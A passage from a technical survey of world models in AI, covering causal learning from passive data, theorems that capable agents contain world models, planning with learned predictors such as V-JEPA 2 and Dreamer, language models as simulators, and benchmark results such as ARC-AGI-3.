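Retraining the model on its own wins fixes this gradually. The model wins every game it starts with a diamond and half of those it starts with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1 and 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to the best policy in the limit, and suggest that this is one reason language models become more capable when they are later trained on their own outputs.

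### Learning to experiment by watching

Passive data can still teach a system how to find out what causes what. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained transformer-based agents to imitate an expert working with five variables, A to E. How the variables affected one another changed between episodes. The expert set each variable in turn, observed the results, and then used those results to make a chosen variable as large as possible.

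During training, D never affected E, either directly or through another variable. In the test systems, E depended mainly on D. The agents carried out the experiments, discovered the new connection and used it to earn nearly the best possible reward. Their choices were closer to the ideal strategy than those made by simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

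In another version with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered in each episode. The agents learned to experiment on only those five, even when that combination of five hadn't appeared in training.

This doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues, because the expert in these recordings had no private information about the connections. It learned about them from experiments whose results the agents could also see. In the example with the boxes, the expert knew something that the recording left out. Lampinen and colleagues also let the agents experiment during the test, and found that just observing the variables wasn't enough. Passive training taught the agents a method for discovering causes, which they then had to apply. The systems were small and had no feedback loops, so we don't know how well this would work with more complicated ones.

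### How much text reveals about causes

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, has argued that a system which only optimises some property of observed data can't learn more than associations. Lampinen and colleagues reply that text isn't purely observational. An experiment's result still shows the effects of an intervention when someone reads about it, and the web contains many scientific papers and accounts of people fixing faulty software.

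A language model also has to predict both effects and causes. It has to predict an effect to continue "She let go of the glass, and it", and a cause to continue "The glass was in pieces because". Text often includes people's reasons for acting as well. A driver who writes "I braked because a child ran into the road" supplies the reason that the driving log omitted.

Explanations can even determine what an agent learns when its other data are ambiguous. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to pick up an object that was unique in its colour, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. They also trained the agents to predict written explanations that mentioned only one of these features. In later tests, each object was unique in a different feature, and the agents chose the one that was unique in the feature the explanations had mentioned. This happened whichever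 feature the researchers had picked for the explanations, so false explanations would presumably have misled the agents just as easily.

They also gave Chinchilla, which had been trained only to predict text, a written version of a task in which it had to experiment to find which feature mattered. The prompt contained four solved examples, in which the right feature was always one of the same two. When a third feature was the right one in a new problem, Chinchilla could find it, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had selected examples that worked well on the first two features, so the result shows only what the model could do with a good prompt.

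Text therefore avoids much of the problem with the driving log, but people write more about experiments that worked, and they often describe a correlation as if it were a cause. Learning facts about interventions also doesn't ensure that a language model treats its own tokens as interventions. It may have learned what braking does from a driving manual and still treat its own guess about an author as evidence.

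### From competence to a world model

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to the world without an internal model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that agents that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have such a model. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, so their result concerns the effects of actions.

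They assume an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and probabilities that don't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other, always sees the current state, and never chooses at random. Each of its goals is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, where n is the goal depth. For every goal, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the failure rate.

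The proof extracts the probabilities by giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 30% of the time and then closes again. The robot must press a red or blue button, then push the door ten times. It succeeds if it presses red and the door opens at most r times, or if it presses blue and the door opens more than r times. The button it presses shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

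| r | At most r openings | More than r openings | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | blue |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | blue |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | red |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | red |

The best agent switches to red at r = 3. Anyone who sees this can work out that the door opens between about 26% and 35% of the time, without watching a push. More pushes would narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point. With a failure rate of 0.4, for example, it could press red at r = 2, because 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62.

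Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated probability P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of 0.3 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.2, this gives a maximum error of 0.24 at depth 10, 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have an accurate model if it maintains that rate on deep enough goals. For rare events, the maximum error can be larger than the probability. If the probability is 0.001 and the failure rate is 0.2, the maximum error at depth 100 is 0.005, five times the probability, so the agent may not have learned about the event at all.

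Short-sighted agents don't need such a model. If a robot only has to get a door open with its next action, it only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It will push whether pushing works 90% of the time and pulling 20%, or pushing 50% and pulling 40%. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is perfect at such one-step goals, the size of any transition probability can't be inferred from its choices. This doesn't show that next-token predictors can do without a model, because they output probabilities instead of choosing actions to reach a goal.

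They also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the extracted probabilities still became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

Richens and colleagues infer a world model from an agent's competence. They don't show that a good predictor is competent, or that training on prediction leads to competence. To apply their theorem to a language model, someone would first have to show that the model achieves many deep goals in some environment. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state, so it doesn't cover cases like the driving log, where something hidden causes the problem. Finally, it shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that information to plan.

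A sceptic could also say that the conclusion is close to the assumption. An agent that always bets correctly on how often a door will open has to have information about how often it opens. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes this easier to see. It extends the theorem to agents that can't see the full state, and notes that on these goals such an agent can do as well as possible by choosing the right first action and then moving at random, so it needs its knowledge only for the first choice.

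The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes finds counterintuitive. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could perform perfectly without a model of the underlying world. Cifuentes also shows that the extension covers agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below 1/2. Above that rate, an agent could choose every first action by coin toss, and its choices would reveal nothing.

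Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is equally competent at everything. They prove that an imperfect agent that chooses actions using only its goal and the current state will exceed any given failure rate below 1 at some goal depth. This does limited damage to the original theorem, which assumes competence only up to a fixed depth, and an agent that can't remember which subgoals it has completed will naturally struggle with long sequences. But it does make it hard to obtain a guarantee about the whole environment.

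They therefore test one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on how often the door opens, its choices give an accurate estimate of that probability, even if the agent is wrong about the rest of the building. Their method certifies the agent's knowledge by checking it against the true probability, so whoever uses the method must already know that probability.

Even a complete model of this kind leaves out some causal knowledge. Suppose a switch turns on a lamp and a fan together. An agent can learn exactly what the switch does without learning whether the lamp's heat starts the fan. It can achieve any goal that involves the switch, but it can't predict whether the fan will still start after someone removes the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in the environment requires more causal knowledge than achieving new goals in an unchanged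 environment.

### A world model whose only action is adding a token

*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) claims that every language model that generates text one token at a time is already a world model, though a very restricted one. The state is the text so far, and the only kind of action is adding a token. The transition is completely predictable, since adding "mouse" to "The cat chases the" always gives "The cat chases the mouse". The trained network is the policy that chooses the token.

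These definitions are consistent, but they don't depend on what a network has learned. The rule for adding a token is the same before and after training, so under them a network with random weights has the same world model as the best chatbot. Dubois concedes that the transition is trivial and that all the content is in the policy. He says his view predicts that language models will develop internal representations of the world, and cites Othello-GPT's board as support. But that prediction can't follow from a definition that also covers untrained networks. The Othello-GPT experiments are good evidence of a world model whether or not we accept the definition.

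The definition also treats adding text as the action, which is wrong for planning. A model can predict with certainty how adding the word "brake" will change a driving log, but a planner needs to predict what braking does on the road. Dubois remarks that a language model is both the simulator of the world and the agent acting in it. Combining these roles causes self-delusions, because the model has no way to treat the tokens it chose differently from the tokens that report what happened.

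A more useful way to treat a language model as a world model is to give it a description of a situation and an action and have it predict a description of the result. The transitions are then no longer trivial, and researchers can check them against what actually happens.

Dubois identifies a shortage of data as a practical obstacle to training models directly on actions. He estimates that there are about 10 trillion tokens of text to learn from, but only about a billion recorded examples of an observation, an action and the next observation. Many of those records, like the driving log, will also include the action but omit the reason for it.

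## Planning with learned predictors

Recordings that include actions are scarce, but a system might not need many. It could learn how the world changes from passive data such as video, then use a few recordings with actions to learn how its own actions affect those changes. Researchers have tested this idea and related ones on robots, video games, text games and puzzles by measuring whether a learned predictor helps an agent choose actions.

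### Planning by rollout

An agent with a predictor can try out actions before taking them. A planning program proposes many sequences of actions, runs a rollout for each, and scores the predicted outcomes, for example by how close they come to a goal. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes what happens, and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. For a planner that looks H steps ahead, Zhu describes the task as choosing the actions that minimise

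E[dist(z_H, z_goal)],

where z_H is the predicted representation after the last action, z_goal is the representation of the goal, and dist is a measure of the distance between them.

A planner usually can't try every sequence of actions. With five possible actions and ten steps, there are almost 10 million. The cross-entropy method samples some sequences at random, keeps the best ones, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats this several times.

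Searching for the best forecast also makes the predictor's errors more harmful. Suppose 800 action sequences would all end equally far from the goal, and the predictor's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The sequence with the best forecast will appear to end about 3 cm closer to the goal than it would. A planner therefore tends to choose actions whose forecasts are too optimistic, though replanning after every step limits the harm.

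An agent can also train a policy by reinforcement learning on experience simulated by the predictor. The trained policy then chooses actions without search. Both search and policy training need a predictor that takes actions as input. Zhu notes that an inverse model could infer which action would produce each change that a passive predictor forecasts, but the agent may be unable to cause some of those changes.

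### A robot arm planning from video

Meta tried the first method with V-JEPA 2, whose encoder had learned to predict representations from over a million hours of video. In *V-JEPA 2*, the researchers froze this encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings of a remotely controlled robot arm. The recordings included failures, and the training used no rewards or task descriptions. Each action was seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. Part of the loss came from two-step rollouts, in which the predictor received its own first prediction as input.

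The researchers then used the predictor to control robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the recordings. They specified each goal with a photograph, and the planner searched for actions that would bring the predicted representation close to the photograph's. They compared this method with Octo, a policy pretrained on more than a million robot recordings and then trained to imitate the actions in the same collection used to train V-JEPA 2's predictor. Each figure below covers 20 trials.

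| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but the two systems differ in their pretraining, networks and way of choosing actions, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from planning. The numbers are also noisy. V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing the cup than at just grasping it, even though the longer task includes a grasp.

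The predictor's estimates of the effects of actions were only roughly right. In one reaching task, the correct movement was 10 cm, but a movement of about 5 cm in the same direction scored best with the predictor. Planning again after each action can correct this kind of error. If each movement covered half the remaining distance, three movements would leave 1.25 cm.

People did much of the long-range planning. The planner looked only one action ahead in a comparison for which the researchers report the search settings. A planner like this struggles to move a cup across a table, because reaching for the cup doesn't make the scene look more like the goal photograph, which shows the cup in its new place. The researchers therefore supplied two extra photographs, one of the cup in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the system switched between goals after a fixed number of steps.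 They acknowledge that planning without such sub-goals is harder, because errors accumulate over longer predictions and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

The researchers compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a video generator they fine-tuned on the same robot recordings. In one laboratory, planning with Cosmos never picked up and placed an object successfully, while planning with V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. Choosing each action took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, even though the planner tried ten times as many actions with V-JEPA 2. Latent prediction has a clear practical advantage here. The test is weaker evidence about which training target leads a model to learn more physics, because the planner tried so many fewer actions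 with Cosmos.

### Practising inside a learned simulator

The Dreamer agents use the second method, training a policy on simulated experience. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) tested one version, DreamerV3, in Minecraft, a video game that randomly generates a world for each new game. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds without recordings of human play, by playing for 100 million steps and training on that experience.

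The researchers also tested whether DreamerV3's useful representations came from learning from rewards or from reconstructing the agent's observations. They blocked each source in turn and found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction, which requires no information about the task. But the policy still needed rewards to learn which actions were good, so the experiment separates reconstruction from reward only as sources of representations.

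Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned Minecraft without playing the real game. A network with 2 billion parameters learned to simulate the game from recordings, and a policy then practised inside the simulation. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds using only recorded data, and it did much better than OpenAI's VPT agent while using a hundredth as much data.

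Two comparisons within the Dreamer 4 experiments are more informative than the one with VPT. Policies that practised in the simulator did better than those that only imitated recorded players, which suggests that the simulated experience was useful. Among the policies that only imitated players, those that used the simulator's representations did better than those that used representations from Google's Gemma 3 and those that learned from scratch. So learning to predict the game helped an agent choose actions even without rollouts.

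Zhu describes a similar result for Fast-WAM, a network that learned to predict both video and actions. When it output only actions, it remained competitive with systems that also generated video. An agent's success therefore doesn't show that its rollouts are accurate, or even that it uses them.

### High rewards with poor rollouts

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested rollouts directly on simple simulated tasks where the true state is known: swinging a pendulum upright, swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, and touching a target with a two-jointed arm.

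Let f be the true change from one state to the next, f̂ the learned one, and r the function that takes a true state to the model's representation of it. They call a model faithful if

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

for every state s and action a, and no two states have the same representation. The equation means that predicting from today's representation gives the same result as waiting for the world to change and then encoding it. A collapsed encoder would satisfy the equation, which is why the definition needs the other condition.

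To measure violations of the equation, they gave a model the start of an episode and the actions that followed, then compared its rollout with the representations of what actually happened. On this measure, called latent rollout consistency, 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than always predicting the average. To test the other condition, they trained probes to read the position and velocity from the representations.

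The three models differ in what they learn from. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstructing observations. LeWM is a JEPA that learns without rewards, and a planner uses its rollouts after training. The table gives results for the cart and pole, with exact states or images as input. A velocity error of 100% means that a probe did no better than one trained on shuffled labels.

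| Model | Consistency after 10 steps, states | Consistency after 10 steps, images | Velocity error, states | Velocity error, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95% | 64% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97% | 30% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| LeWM | 100% | 97% | 0.7% | 10.2% |

Across the three tasks, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards from images even when their rollouts were poor. In one version of the cart task, TD-MPC2's consistency after 30 steps was only 5%, but its reward was 865, almost as high as the 878 it earned from exact states. In the same version, LeWM had a consistency of 94% but a reward of only 195.

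The way each system chooses actions can explain this. DreamerV3's trained policy chooses actions directly. TD-MPC2 also learns a policy, along with a value network that estimates the total future reward from a state, so it can do well without long forecasts. LeWM has neither and depends on its rollouts. Swinging up the pole takes more than 30 steps, so accurate forecasts over 30 steps weren't enough. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider even scored LeWM's rollouts with a probe trained on the true states, which worked better than comparing representations.

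### Why velocity is hard to learn from images

A single image doesn't show speed, so a model has to infer velocity from at least two positions:

v ≈ (x_t − x_{t−1}) / Δt.

If images are 0.02 seconds apart and each position is wrong by up to 1 mm, the velocity calculated from them can be wrong by 0.1 metres per second. That error alone would put the predicted cart 5 cm from the real one after half a second of rollout. The models' prediction errors were largest at high speeds. The orbit networks had a similar difficulty with acceleration.

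To test this explanation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new versions of the models that received the true velocities along with the images. In a rollout, the models got the velocity only at the start. TD-MPC2's consistency after ten steps rose from 30% to 81%, and LeWM's from 97% to almost 100%, but DreamerV3's didn't improve. Rewards hardly changed for TD-MPC2, rose only from 151 to 178 for LeWM, and fell for DreamerV3. Missing velocity therefore explains part of the problem with rollouts but very little of the difference in rewards.

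Images are also a complicated function of the state. In another experiment, LeWM received the exact state after it passed through up to three layers that scrambled the numbers without losing information. The planner solved the task with no layers or one, but failed with two or three. LeWM had all the information it needed, but its training didn't produce a representation that made the state easy to recover and predict.

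### How much faithfulness matters

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models they studied solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. That seems too strong for LeWM with exact states, which had a consistency of 99.9% after 30 steps on the cart task and a reward of 757. Elsewhere they describe their results more cautiously, as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control requires an accurate model.

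The comparison between models may also favour LeWM. The test episodes used random actions, as did half of LeWM's training episodes, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 had learned from their own attempts at the task. This difference in training data can't easily explain why DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 had much worse rollouts with images than with exact states, because the image and state versions of each model were trained and tested in the same way.

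Faithfulness is also stricter than planning requires. Zhu defines a representation as control-sufficient if an agent using it can do as well as one that has the whole history. A representation could be control-sufficient for one task and still discard much of the state. In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the true simulator and added noise. Noise in the dynamics lowered both consistency and reward, while probes still read the state perfectly. Noise in the encoder could make consistency collapse while reward stayed high. So neither a good probe result nor a consistency score reliably indicates how well an agent will do.

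These results don't conflict with Richens and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem applies to agents that can achieve many deep goals and each agent here learned only one task. An accurate model should matter more when the goal changes. The taxi network navigated well until it faced a detour, which is a reason not to judge a system only by the task it trained on.

### Language models as simulators

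*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldEvolver, a system that uses a language model to simulate two text games: ALFWorld, where the player does household tasks, and ScienceWorld, where the player does simple science experiments.

At each turn, the agent proposes an action and the simulator predicts the game's response. If the simulator assigns its prediction a high enough probability, the agent sees the prediction and chooses again. The system then carries out the chosen action and stores the actual result. If the prediction was wrong, a language model writes a rule meant to prevent the same mistake. Later predictions can draw on the stored results and rules, but no network's weights change.

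This made the predictions much more accurate. With Google's Gemma-4-26B, the share of predictions that exactly matched the game's reply rose from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% in ScienceWorld. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning the games' wording, since a correct prediction in different words doesn't count as a match.

The effect on the agents was much smaller. ReAct and ReflAct are two ways of prompting a language model to reason before it acts. The table gives the number of tasks each agent solved in at least one of five attempts, calculated from the paper's percentages.

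| Agent | ALFWorld, no simulator | ALFWorld, WorldEvolver | ScienceWorld, no simulator | ScienceWorld, WorldEvolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, ReAct | 32 of 134 | 35 | 40 of 90 | 47 |
| Gemma-4-26B, ReflAct | 35 | 37 | 38 | 45 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct | 66 | 68 | 59 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct | 67 | 63 | 54 | 57 |

WorldEvolver helped Gemma in all four cases, though by only two or three tasks in ALFWorld. It helped GPT-5.4-mini in two cases and hurt it in the other two, with overlapping confidence intervals in all four. The agent with WorldEvolver also gets a second chance to choose each action, which may account for part of the gains.

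More accurate predictions didn't reliably lead to better choices. An earlier method, RAWM-φ, predicted the games better than a language model alone, but in all eight cases, agents that used it solved fewer tasks than agents with no simulator. When Zhang and colleagues cleared Gemma's memory before each new episode, exact matches in ScienceWorld fell from 52% to 21%. But in a similar test of planning, clearing the memory before each task lowered the share of solved tasks by only about one percentage point.

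Zhang and colleagues point out that a wrong prediction does harm only if it changes the action and the agent can't recover after seeing the real result. In these experiments, the agent and the simulator were also the same language model, so apart from what it retrieves from memory, the simulator can provide only information that the agent's own network could already work out. In a preliminary test, Gemma chose a teacher's action more often when given perfect predictions and less often when given noisy ones. A better simulator could therefore still be useful, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences.

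### Rubik's Cube and later reinforcement learning

A world model could also make later training more effective. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) tested this with transformers that solve Rubik's Cubes. Each transformer receives the colours of a scrambled cube and learns to predict the moves of a shortest solution. It never receives the positions in between, so it has to keep track of the cube's state on its own.

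Some networks also learned to predict the colour of every square after each move, either in an earlier stage, on random moves, or while learning the solutions. This is a form of compositional training. Linear probes decoded the cube's state more accurately from these networks. Replacing the decoded state with another cube's also made them more likely to choose a good move for the other cube.

All the networks then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded sequences that solved the cube. The table gives the share of standard 3×3 cubes that they solved within three moves of the shortest solution.

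| What the network learned | Half the data | All the data | Half the data, then reinforcement learning on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Cube state first, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Both together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

Reinforcement learning improved the networks that had learned only moves by 2.2 percentage points, and the others by about 4. The networks that learned both together used the same cubes and solutions as those that learned only moves, but got much more information about each example.

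Gupta and colleagues tested whether networks that represent the cube more accurately gain more from later reinforcement learning. They trained 41 networks for each of two cube sizes, varying only the amount of training on cube states. The correlation between probe accuracy and the gain from reinforcement learning was 0.80 for the 2×2 cube and 0.35 for the 3×3 cube. When they excluded the networks with the lowest probe accuracy, the correlations rose to 0.94 and 0.84.

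But a correlation can be high even when the effect is small. On the 3×3 cube, the average gain rose only from 4.7 to 6.0 points across the remaining groups, and the excluded group had gained 5.6. Gupta and colleagues explain that the excluded networks had more room to improve because they solved so few cubes at first. On the 2×2 cube, the average gain rose from 0.6 points in the lowest group to 23.9 in the highest. Networks that solve almost no cubes get almost no rewards to learn from, so representing the cube well may have helped mostly by getting them to their first successes.

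The correlation also doesn't show that a better internal representation of the cube caused the gain. More training on cube states improved the probe results, but it may have improved other things in the network. This training used explicit labels for every square, which ordinary next-token prediction doesn't provide. The experiment supports the claim that a good world model makes later training more effective, but the networks that only predicted moves had the worst representations of the cube and gained the least.

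### Unfamiliar games

The best current systems can do well in worlds they have never seen. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games that come without instructions, so a player must work out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. In the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that when the games were released in March, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

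A system would struggle to score 62.7% without quickly learning what actions do in a new environment, which it needs to know to plan. But next-token training alone can't explain the rise in scores, because the model that scored 0.50% had also learned to predict text. More or better pretraining may have contributed, but developers also train such systems with reinforcement learning, often on tasks where the system acts and sees the results. The systems can also reason at length before each move, and this reasoning may include written rollouts.

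The software around the model also affects the score. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the games. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The 37-point difference can't come from pretraining, because the model was the same.

To separate these contributions, developers could test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, using the same harness and amount of reasoning. But a low score before reinforcement learning would be hard to interpret, because a model trained only to predict text may represent how a game works without producing moves aimed at winning. Developers could also apply the same reinforcement learning to models that differ only in their pretraining, as Gupta and colleagues did with small networks. This would show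 how much prediction contributes to later learning, but it would be very expensive with a leading model.

Limiting how much a finished model can write before each move would take far fewer resources, and would show how much its score depends on reasoning during the game. Researchers could also have the model predict the next screen before it acts, then replace some predictions with correct or deliberately wrong ones. If correct predictions raised its score and wrong ones lowered it, the model would be using predictions to choose its moves, and its own predictions would have room to improve. If neither changed the score, the model might be choosing its moves another way, or relying on predictions it doesn't write down.
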